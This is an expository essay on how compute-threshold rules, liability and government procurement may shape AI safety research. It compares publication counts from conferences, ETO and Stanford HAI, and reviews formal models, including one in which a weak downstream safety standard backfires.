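# How compute rules, liability and government purchasing affect AI safety research

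## Three ways to create demand for safety research

AI safety research produces knowledge about how to prevent harm from AI systems. Universities, non-profit groups and government institutes do some of it. The companies that build the most capable models also do some, and they have the computing power and the closest access to those models. A government can fund more of this research through grants, tax credits or free computing time. It can also give companies reasons to do or buy the research themselves. Three instruments can do this: rules that apply once a developer uses a certain amount of computing power, legal liability for harm, and government purchasing. Most of what economists know about how regulation, liability and purchasing affect research comes from medicine, energy and defence rather than AI.

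### What a company gets back

A company that pays for research recovers only the benefit it can charge for or use to win customers. The rest goes to rivals who copy the result, later researchers and the public. Economists call this the appropriability problem. The company will stop spending when another dollar of research earns it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would produce several dollars of benefit for society as a whole.

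Arrow (1962) gave the argument its classic form in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Suppose a firm runs elaborate tests and discovers that a metal resists high heat. The finding benefits everyone who later uses the metal for that property, and any inventor it prompts to test related metals. A patent law that made all of them pay would be hopelessly complicated. Selling the finding as information is no easier, because a buyer cannot judge its worth until he has heard it, and by then he has it for nothing. Arrow added that research is risky and that a finding costs the same to produce however many people use it. For all these reasons, he expected private firms to spend too little on research, especially basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research.

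*A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites an estimate from three decades of American company data that puts the return on research at about 60% for society and about 15% for the firm that pays. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives a range of £5 to £20 in social value for each pound spent, which is wide enough to suggest caution. Both figures describe research in general and are not estimates for AI safety. Bloom and colleagues also describe an opposite effect, in which a firm gains more from research than society does. For example, a drug company may spend billions on a medicine barely better than a rival's because the small improvement captures the market.

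The argument applies fairly directly to AI. Arbel (2026) observes in *Catalytic Regulation* that a laboratory that publishes a breakthrough in understanding how models reason cannot stop its competitors from adopting it. If safety helps to sell the product, the laboratory has a reason to keep the breakthrough secret. The appropriability problem can therefore reduce both how much research laboratories do and how much they share.

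Harm to outsiders is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and gives the example of people whose faces appear in sexual images without their consent. These people are not the companies' customers, so the companies gain little from using safety techniques that would protect them, and even perfect patents on those techniques would not change that.

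Both gaps are wider for some kinds of safety work than for others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They annoy customers and slow sales, so a company that fixed them would win business, and companies already have a commercial reason to look for a fix. A company that makes a rare catastrophe less likely has little to show customers. Trout works for an AI insurer and argues for compulsory insurance, and his evidence that companies neglect such risks is mostly a handful of press stories about hurried tests and a disbanded team at OpenAI. Still, the distinction seems right, and it matters for judging any policy, because money aimed at hallucinations may only replace what companies would have spent anyway.

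### Cheaper research and more valuable research

Supply-side support makes safety research cheaper, and grants let researchers pursue questions that no customer would pay for. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, leads a fund called the Alignment Project. GovConExec, a trade publication, reported that new pledges from OpenAI and Microsoft had helped bring the fund above $36.3 million, and that its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, recommends other supply-side measures, including tax incentives, subsidies and shared computing.

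A demand-side incentive is a rule, a legal risk or a purchase that makes safety research worth more to the firm that would do it or pay for it. A simple example is how the US Army Air Corps bought aircraft before the Second World War, which C. J. Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. The Air Corps would announce a competition for a new type of aircraft and describe in general terms what it wanted. Each company that entered built its prototypes, usually one to three, with its own money. The Air Corps then flew them at Dayton and gave the winner a production contract, while the other companies lost the money they had spent. Several companies therefore did the research without a research budget from the Air Corps.

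Writers on innovation policy define demand-side policy differently. The OECD's *Intelligent Demand* lists procurement, regulation and standards as its main forms and omits liability. Bloom and colleagues say even grants and tax credits raise demand for research, since firms want more of it when it costs them less, while Arbel uses "demand" only for tax credits to people who buy safe AI products. The simplest test is whether a policy lowers the cost of doing the research (supply) or raises the value of having the result (demand).

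### From the lever to the research budget

A compute-based rule imposes duties on a developer when the compute used to train a model, measured in total arithmetic operations (FLOP), reaches a threshold. The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York contain such thresholds. Such a rule could lead a developer to fund safety research by requiring it to find and reduce certain serious risks. If its staff discover that no existing method is adequate, management might pay for a new one.

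A requirement creates demand for safety research mainly when companies find that no existing method can satisfy it. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a research agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, states that the field still lacks a scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy. If so, a developer under a strict duty to prove its model trustworthy would have to do research. But legislators have reason to write duties that companies can meet, such as publishing a policy, running a test or reporting an accident. A company can meet these duties without learning anything new, or avoid them by training its next model just below the compute threshold.

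Some proposals would reserve a share of computing power for safety work. OpenAI once voluntarily pledged a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but according to Arbel, the team got 1% to 2%. A binding rule would have given the team a claim to the difference, though safety research also needs researchers and good questions.

Liability gives companies a reason to fund safety research that reduces the damages they expect to pay. Under negligence, a company pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Families of chatbot users, for example, have sued Character.AI and OpenAI. As a hypothetical example, if an accident would cost a company $100 million in damages and a research project would cut the probability of that accident from 5% to 2%, the project is worth up to $3 million to the company.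 If the company could pay only $20 million before going bankrupt, the project is worth only up to $600,000 to it, even though the victims could lose just as much. A firm ignores the part of a possible harm that exceeds what it could pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

The choice between negligence and strict liability may affect how much safety research companies do. Under negligence, a company owes nothing if a court would regard its care as reasonable, so it can adopt the methods everyone else uses without looking for better ones. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the accidents those methods fail to prevent, which gives it a reason to improve on them. However, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, warn that heavy liability can discourage innovation altogether, because the innovator bears most of the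 losses and collects only part of the benefit.

Procurement is government purchasing of goods, services or research under contract. It can create demand for safety research when the government asks for something nobody can yet deliver, such as an AI system whose operators can tell in advance when it will fail. Companies will work on the problem if they believe that a large enough sale will follow. Guaranteed demand is an explicit or implicit promise that a firm will be able to sell what it develops to the government. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to hasten Covid-19 vaccines. He also mentions the dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War as a sign that federal purchasing matters even to leading AI companies. The dispute is evidence that the government has leverage, but it is not evidence that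 this leverage produced any research.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some developers of the most advanced models sell nothing to government agencies, which limits the influence of government purchasing. A demanding standard can also shut out smaller suppliers, because compliance takes substantial resources, as *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) notes. Supporters of demand-side policy often cite its successes. For example, a European Commission document credits regulation, standards or public procurement with a critical role in the Internet, the GSM standard for mobile phones and aircraft jet engines. These cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they show that such policy can work but provide little evidence of how often it does.

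### Why a research contract is a purchase

Governments also buy research directly. A research contract counts as procurement because the agency acts as a customer. It specifies what it wants, and the firm agrees to deliver it and may hope to sell the agency more later. A grant supports a project for the public's benefit, and the funder receives nothing for its own use. In the United States, the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 makes a similar distinction. *Public procurement for innovation* (2015) also classifies research procurement as a demand-side instrument.

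In practice, government purchasing can be hard to distinguish from a grant. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force was choosing winners from drawings and then paying their development costs. If the government reimburses a company's costs whatever happens, the company is in much the same position as one with a grant. Arrow thought such a company still had some incentive to perform well, because past performance would affect who got the next contract. In Europe, public bodies sometimes pay companies to develop a product without committing to buy it. Some scholars regard this practice, called pre-commercial procurement, as a form of supply-side support.

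AI also has borderline cases. In 2026 DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation, which mainly gives grants to universities, launched AI Forge. According to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*, the programme lists fifteen research challenges tied to national security needs and invites universities and industry to respond. The list resembles a customer's specification, but a university department may respond without intending to sell anything. For a company, the important question is whether it expects to make a sale at the end.

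### Research, compliance work and routine practice

A policy can raise a company's spending on safety without producing any new knowledge. Compliance work means applying known methods and writing documents to satisfy a rule. Safety practice is wider and includes everything a careful developer does routinely, such as running an existing test on each new model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models AI companies' incentives to invest in safety, but the companies in the model invest by buying more training data. That may well make their products safer, but it is not research in the sense used here, and a result about such spending need not hold for research.

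The boundary between research and routine or compliance work is sometimes hard to find. A developer might have to report whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Giving the model an existing set of questions is routine practice, and writing up the answers for the regulator is compliance work. If the model answers every question correctly, the set can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Staff who then design and run a new trial to measure how much the model helps people without training in biology are doing research. But the same legal duty prompted all of this work, and the company's accounts may record it as one item.

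Companies also have reasons to blur the boundary. Bloom and colleagues cite a study of Chinese firms that relabelled a substantial amount of ordinary spending as research after a change in the tax rules. Arbel acknowledges that AI also poses a further difficulty, because scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a developer can present ordinary progress as progress in safety.

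Safety work itself comes in several kinds, and the levers need not affect them alike:

- In training models to follow intentions, often called alignment, researchers look for methods that make a model do what its developers and users mean it to do.
- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends to government as a help in deploying advanced systems safely where the stakes are high.
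- People who work on robustness and red-teaming attack a model with hostile or unusual inputs and try to make it withstand them.
- Safeguards against misuse, such as filters and account monitoring, stop people from using a capable model to do harm.
- Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could, for instance, help to build a weapon or break into a computer network.
- Multi-agent safety deals with harms that arise when many AI systems act on one another.
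- Researchers in safety by design try to build systems of a new type, whose safety they could guarantee in advance.

### Volume and direction

A policy can change the volume of safety research (how much people do) without changing its direction (which questions they work on), or the reverse. Arbel sees the American tax credit for rare-disease drugs as changing the direction of research, because drug companies already had plenty of money and the credit changed where they spent the next dollar.

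Greater demand for research may not increase the amount of research done. Bloom and colleagues consider a case in which the number of scientists is fixed and the government makes firms want more research. Scientists' wages rise, but the amount of research stays the same. They call the case extreme, since people do retrain and migrate, but something like it could hold in the short run for a small speciality such as AI safety. A company under a new legal duty might hire its researchers away from a university, where they were working on something else.

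A badly written rule can also push research in the wrong direction. In the 1950s engineers were exploring dozens of types of nuclear reactor. According to Bryan and Teodoridis, by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety regulation favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the world's nuclear industry, although experts at the time did not think them the most promising design for efficiency or safety. This is one case, and other forces also shaped the industry, but a law that requires today's best AI safety technique could likewise divert research from alternatives, especially safety by design, which would replace present techniques altogether.

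In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should get more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many experts asked for an increase, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that research on catastrophic risks is the neglected part. An opinion survey is weak evidence for this, but if he is right, a policy could do a great deal of good by moving safety researchers from everyday problems to catastrophic risks. A count of all safety papers would not show this shift.

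## Counting safety research and tracing its causes

To find out whether a rule, a lawsuit or a government contract led to more safety research, someone has to count the research before and after, and then exclude other explanations for the change. Counting is hard because researchers who have tried it disagree about what safety research is, and they can count only published work.

### Three counts of published papers

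The most detailed series covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. In 2026 its compilers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covered work on the most advanced models and on systems that pursue the wrong goals. Another class covered explainability, reliability and truthfulness, a third covered ethics and fairness, and the remaining papers counted as general capabilities.

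| Year | Safety's share of the total | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks all kinds of AI research, in journals and online archives as well as at conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles in English between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. ETO counts as safety research any work on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few bad side effects, including, for example, a paper on bias in credit scoring.

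ETO's share is 2% and the conference share is 8.3%, even though ETO defines safety research more broadly. Most of the difference comes from the dates covered. From 2019 to 2023, the three conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%, which is less than half of ETO's figure, as one would expect from a narrower definition. The shares are also calculated from different kinds of totals. ETO's total includes a great deal of applied work, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI in medicine alone at roughly a tenth of English-language AI research.

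A third count is harder to reconcile with the conference series. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers at six conferences that match keywords related to "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, explainability, and security and safety. It found 329 in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. At the four general conferences, which include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, these papers made up about 8% of the total in 2025, a share the report describes as flat since 2019. In the conference series, safety's share rose about eighteenfold over the same six years.

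Both could be right. If papers about misbehaving language models replaced papers about fairness or privacy, a broad category would hold steady while a narrow one inside it grew. But the keywords probably miss a lot too, because researchers keep inventing terms and a keyword list goes out of date. Stanford HAI found 641 papers on security and safety in 2025 at six conferences, whereas the language model classified 744 papers as safety research at only three of them. The difference matters for judging a policy, because one series shows an enormous increase that needs explaining, while the growth in the other reflects only larger conferences.

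### How far to trust the labels

ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might concern safety and marked each as safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them, and their marks matched the staff's 75% of the time. ETO then trained a classifier to imitate these judgments. ETO's *Documentation* reports that, when tested on articles staff had marked, the classifier found about 80% of the safety articles, and about 73% of its safety labels were correct. Given how often informed people disagreed, a classifier could hardly do much better. It may do worse on AI research as a whole, where safety articles are far rarer and false positives can make up a larger share of its safety labels.

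A constant error does little harm to a study of growth. If a classifier always catches 80% of safety papers, the measured growth rate equals the true one. An error that changes over time can distort the rate. If a group called its work "robustness" in 2021 and calls the same work "language model safety" in 2024, the count rises even though the work hasn't changed. ETO's method carries a related risk because some of the rules that produced its training labels used the publication year as a clue, which could build some growth into the series. The conference series is weakest on interpretability, its largest category of safety papers, because that work is closely related to the explainability papers the series excludes.

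Joining different editions of the same count is also unsafe. ETO's earlier edition, for 2018 to 2023, had American authors on 30% of safety articles, or roughly 13,500. Its current edition, for 2019 to 2024, has them on 21%, or 11,829. The figures fell because ETO changed how it matches authors to organisations, not because American research shrank while the field grew rapidly. An analyst who joined the two editions could mistake that change for the effect of a policy.

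### What companies publish and what they keep

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research by five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, it classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. Institutions that shared a paper each got credit in proportion to their number of authors. On that basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. These shares are high partly because the category is broad and includes, for example, bias and work on products already in use.

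Counts of safety research easily miss the companies that matter most to AI policy. OpenAlex, the public database that Strauss and colleagues started from, contained no Anthropic papers, so they collected those from the company's website. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an independent analyst tried to track individual companies. The analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the title alone whether each was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The analyst considers Anthropic's fall very robust and concludes that its reputation as the safety company comes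 mostly from its record around 2023. The analyst also acknowledges that the share of safety work inside Anthropic may not have changed, because its product staff may simply have begun to publish more, which would lower the safety share of its posts even if the safety team were as busy as ever.

Companies can also publish less while doing more research, or the reverse. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the institutions in their sample published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, and they cite press reports that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons. If a company doubled its safety research but published half as large a share of it, none of these counts would change.

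The law itself could lower a count of safety papers without reducing the amount of research. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company's records of how people use its model may reveal bias or leaks of private data, but fear of lawsuits gives the company a reason not to share them. Stricter liability might therefore lead a company to do more research and publish less of it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the research exemptions in the EU AI Act, argues that ordinary publication practices at AI conferences can trigger duties under the Act. Researchers might respond by releasing less of their work.

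The counts also omit some published safety work. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model. Much of a system card reports routine practice, but a company that invents a new test for dangerous capabilities may describe it only there.

Instead of counting papers, an evaluator could use scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) to check whether models have become safer. Many of these scores rise with general capability, so the evaluator would first have to predict each model's safety score from its general ability and then credit research only with what remains. The results also depend on which test is used. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned ratings of "good" or "very good" in ordinary use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, but that every model tested did worse against prompts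 written to defeat its safeguards.

### Staff, budgets and computing power

Staff counts approximate research effort better than paper counts do. One running estimate is that about 300 people worked full-time in technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Over the same period, the number in policy and other non-technical work rose from about 100 to 500. The compiler listed organisations known for safety work and guessed their staff numbers from their websites. This method leaves out university researchers who never describe themselves as safety specialists, and probably company employees in other departments.

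Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, while the estimated number of technical staff doubled. Specialists are very unlikely to have become eight times as productive, and most of the growth came from people outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Some of the growth may also have come from specialists submitting work to conferences that they would once have posted online.

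Budgets would be a better guide to a company's priorities, but the available figures combine research with other spending. Stanford HAI reports a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. That money covers specialist staff, technical systems and legal services, so much of it may go to compliance.

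Outsiders know even less about how much computing power goes to safety research. The share reported for OpenAI's safety team covers only one team at one company. The average score on an index of how much AI companies disclose about their models fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI lists computing resources among the major gaps. Even with full disclosure, some computing time would be hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the computing time as either safety research or product development.

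### What happened in 2024

Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, or by a factor of 3.7. The conferences themselves grew from 6,619 papers to 8,905, a factor of 1.35. Safety's share went from 1.53% to 4.15%, a factor of 2.7. Multiplying the two factors gives the total:

370 / 101 = (8,905 / 6,619) × (4.15% / 1.53%) ≈ 1.35 × 2.7 ≈ 3.7

If the share of safety papers had stayed at its 2023 level, the larger conferences would have accepted about 136 of them. Conference growth does not explain the other 234. A law about AI safety is unlikely to have made the conferences bigger, so an evaluator should look at the share. The share is still an imperfect measure, because it also rises when companies stop publishing capabilities research.

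Could a law explain the extra 234 papers? The timing is awkward. Authors submitted their papers to ICLR 2024 in September 2023, to ICML in early 2024 and to NeurIPS in May 2024. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, after all three deadlines. Researchers might have anticipated it, but a great many other things happened while they were doing this work:

- OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and much of the field turned to language models. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886% over the period.
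- Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, which let university researchers take apart and attack a fairly capable model on their own computers.
- Hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- The US National Science Foundation and OpenAI each opened a grant programme for safety research in 2023. These are supply-side measures.
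- Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up a government institute to test models, and the United States soon followed.
- President Biden signed an order in October 2023 that required reports from developers above a compute threshold, and EU negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act that December.

Only the last of the six changes is a demand-side incentive like those a compute-based rule creates. Each of the six could have raised the number of safety papers, and it is impossible to tell from a national total how much each contributed.

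The papers' authorship is another reason for doubt. Over the whole period, Google DeepMind had an author on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper is counted twice, that is about a tenth of the total. Universities wrote many of the others, and most universities are not subject to rules for developers of very large models. Such rules might still affect university research indirectly, if students chose safety because they expected companies to hire for it, but that effect would take years to appear.

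### Designs that could identify a cause

Economists have several ways to separate the effect of a rule from the effects of other events at the time. Each requires a guess about what would have happened without the rule.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a group that was not. Suppose companies under a new rule published 40 safety papers the year before it and 70 the year after, while exempt companies went from 20 to 30. The regulated companies gained 30 papers and the exempt companies gained 10, so the estimated effect of the rule is 20 papers.

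The comparison assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. The exempt companies' output grew by 10 papers, which was a 50% increase. If the regulated companies' output would also have grown by 50% without the rule, it would have reached 60 papers, and the rule's effect is only 10 papers. An analyst can check whether growth by the same number or the same percentage better fits earlier years, but cannot observe what would have happened without the rule.

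The method also requires a comparison group that the rule doesn't affect. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) examines whether American candidates used less AI-generated content once their state's AI law was in force, compared with earlier candidates in that state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Because some laws began partway through a year, the study uses the date of each election to determine whether the law applied. A candidate runs in one state, so it is fairly clear which law applies. But an AI company sells the same model in California, New York and Europe, and a research project it starts to satisfy one of them also benefits the others. Rivals who read the resulting papers may change their own research too. It is therefore hard to find a comparable company that a major AI law doesn't affect.

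An event study tracks the gap between the two groups month by month or year by year, instead of comparing one average before the event with one after. If the gap was already widening long before the event, something else was probably causing it to widen. This design needs a date on which companies learned something new, and legislation rarely has one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. A company could have responded at any point in that period. Lawsuits and accidents are often better events to study because they surprise people. Even then, a paper may appear a year after the work began, which makes it hard to date the response.

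Bunching is an unusually high number of firms or models just below the point where a rule begins to apply. To measure it, an analyst counts models at each level of training compute, fits a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, and uses the curve to predict how many models should lie just below the threshold. If the curve predicts four and there are ten, developers probably kept about six models below the threshold to avoid the rule. This method assumes that the counts would be smooth without the rule, which might not be true if, for instance, many developers rented computing clusters of the same size. Very few companies train models near the thresholds in current law, so two or three extra models could be due to chance.

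Bunching also measures avoidance, not research. It can show that developers find a rule burdensome, but not whether those above the threshold learned anything about safety. Comparing companies just above the threshold with those just below it could mislead if companies choose which side to be on, because those that accept the duties may have cared more about safety in the first place.

The most promising way to trace the causes of safety research may be to match research topics to legal duties. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, mapped groups of papers that cite one another. They found that the European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability, but not in robustness. They suggested that the prospect of a legal duty to explain the decisions of machine learning models may have accelerated European work on interpretability.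 The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), refers to a person's right to an explanation of how an organisation has processed their data, and lawyers have argued about whether this covers such decisions.

They suggested this as a possibility but did not test it. A test would take the growth of European interpretability research after the law and subtract the growth of European robustness research, which the law did not reward in the same way. It would then subtract the same difference for researchers outside Europe. The first subtraction removes anything that helped all European safety research, such as a general increase in university funding, and the second removes any worldwide rise in interest in interpretability. The remainder is the effect of the law, provided that nothing else favoured interpretability specifically in Europe. A European grant programme for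 explainable AI would break that assumption, and lawmakers who want explanations may well fund research on them. The analyst must also decide which topics match the duty before looking at the data, because with enough topics, some will rise after any law.

Two related papers cover parts of this task. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) follows papers on decision trees, a simple kind of predictive model, from 1987 to 2025, and counts how many different input variables in them fall under each of several regulations. It adjusts for the growing number of papers and marks the year of each regulation. A rise after that year would not prove that the regulation caused it, because something else may have drawn researchers to the same variables. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) sorts 558 studies by the types of AI system that the Act names. This is a useful first step in matching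 research to rules, but the studies are about governance and regulation, and the sorting alone cannot show what prompted them.

No published study appears to have estimated the effect of any AI law on the amount or direction of safety research. There also seems to be no published estimate of the GDPR's effect on explainability research, although the data have existed for years. Relevant work is scattered across economics, law and computer science, so a little-noticed working paper may exist.

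### The trap in comparing countries

Without such studies, differences in growth between countries can't be credited to regulation. For example, ETO reports that between 2019 and 2024 safety research grew by 139% in Germany and by 66% in the United States, a difference of 73 percentage points. Germany is subject to EU law, and the United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but this comparison alone doesn't show that European regulation caused the difference.

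The right-hand column of this table shows how much safety's share of each country's AI research grew. It combines the growth in safety articles with ETO's figures for all AI articles.

| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in all AI articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 48% |
| Italy | 176% | 70% | 62% |
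| Canada | 137% | 43% | 66% |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | 67% |
| France | 109% | 11% | 88% |
| Japan | 130% | 14% | 102% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 112% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 407% |

Germany's advantage is 2 percentage points when measured against Canada instead of the United States, minus 226 against China and minus 1,342 against India. The effect can therefore be positive, negative or close to zero depending on the comparison country. China is a poor example of a country without regulation because it introduced its own rules for generative AI in 2023. India had nothing comparable to the AI Act, though it started from very few articles, which makes any percentage change large.

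Measuring safety research as a share of all AI research narrows the differences between countries but still does not support the argument. Safety's share grew by almost exactly as much in Canada as in Germany, and by more in Japan than in any of the three EU countries. The United States is the exception, with the smallest growth in share. One likely reason is that the American field was already large in 2019 and had less room to multiply.

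The comparison also covers the wrong dates. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, before the period starts, and the AI Act came into force only in the period's last few months. At best the comparison could detect a lasting effect of the GDPR or an early response to the AI Act, but it could not distinguish between them. It also counts some papers for more than one country. ETO's *Documentation* explains that an article with authors in Texas and Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan, so a German-American paper adds to both sides. Articles published only in Chinese are not counted.

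By contrast, Stanford HAI's conference data show Europe's output of responsible AI papers growing until 2023 and then falling in both 2024 and 2025, as the AI Act was taking effect. This decline is not clear evidence that the Act damaged research, because it could come from how the analysts assigned papers to countries. The same data show American output falling by exactly half in one year, from 788 papers to 394, while the total grew by 19%. Stanford HAI treats the American fall as real, but so abrupt a change may well come from the way papers were assigned.

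## What formal models predict about safety spending

No one has measured how an AI law affected safety research, so researchers have turned to formal models of how companies would respond to rules and lawsuits. They specify a few companies, the choices open to each, and the profit from each choice, then work out what the companies would do if they wanted only profit. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, so the most useful comparisons are between models with different results.

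### When a minimum standard makes a product less safe

Two companies often share the work of making an AI product. For instance, a company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes usually starts from a larger developer's general model. The developer, called the upstream provider, can make the product safer through training and general tests. The software company, called the downstream firm, can do so through clinical checks and human review.

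Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled what happens when a government sets a minimum level of safety for one of these companies or for both. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces the minimum standards.
2. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The provider decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance.
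4. The downstream firm sees the result and decides how much to add.
5. Customers buy the product, and the companies divide the revenue as agreed. Each bears its own costs.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case neither earns anything.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose customers pay only for safety, and the product's final safety, s, is the provider's effort plus the downstream firm's effort. Each company earns s and spends the square of its own effort, e, so its profit is s − e². Profit is highest at e = 0.5, because beyond that point more effort costs more than it earns. Without a rule, both companies put in 0.5, the product's safety is 1, and each company makes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

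In this example, a law requiring the downstream firm to sell a product with safety of at least 0.9 reduces safety from 1 to 0.9. Without the rule, the downstream firm adds 0.5 whatever the provider does, so a provider that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. Under the rule, a provider that does nothing still gets a product with safety of 0.9, because the downstream firm has to supply all of it. The provider's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9. The downstream firm spends 0.81 on safety and keeps only 0.09, which is still more than it would earn by not selling the product.

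| Minimum standards | Provider's effort | Downstream firm's effort | Final safety | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Downstream 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Downstream 0.9, provider 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Downstream 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Downstream 2, provider 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

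Adding a minimum of 0.5 for the provider restores safety to 1. A standard for the downstream firm alone reduces safety only if it lies between 0.75 and 1. Below 0.75, the provider would lose too much revenue by withdrawing. Above 1, the standard raises safety, although the provider takes all the profit. Above 4, the product would not earn enough to cover the effort the law requires, so neither company would build it.

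Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this type has some weak standard that backfires, provided that costs rise with the square of effort and both companies get part of the revenue. The range of harmful standards is wider when the provider's share is larger. In a revised version, the companies can also invest in performance. Some weak standard still backfires as long as the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. If the market rewarded only performance, safety would already be zero without a rule, so it could not fall. A standard that applies only to the provider never backfires in their model.

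The last row of the table shows that regulation can raise safety and profits together. Both companies would be better off if each put in an effort of 1, but neither can trust the other to do it. The downstream firm moves last and would save money by stopping at 0.5. Standards for both companies remove that option. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this result may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

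How far this applies to real laws is uncertain. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model, which has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, does not measure the effect of any existing law. He also notes that the EU AI Act puts duties on both kinds of company, so it is not the kind of rule that backfires most easily, which covers downstream companies alone. The model also adds the two companies' efforts together, so downstream work can replace any amount of upstream work. Yet Laufer points out that a downstream company cannot easily find flaws inherited from the general AI model. If a standard covered such flaws, the provider would have to keep working on safety or lose the sale.

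### Why another model finds no such effect

Tsoy models a similar division of labour and finds no backfiring. One provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. More safety training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

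In this market, a minimum standard has no effect if it is below the level the agencies would reach anyway, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment. Tsoy attributes the disagreement with the earlier model to that model's squared costs and its lack of explicit competition and fee bargaining. Of these differences, the timing of the bargain seems to matter most.

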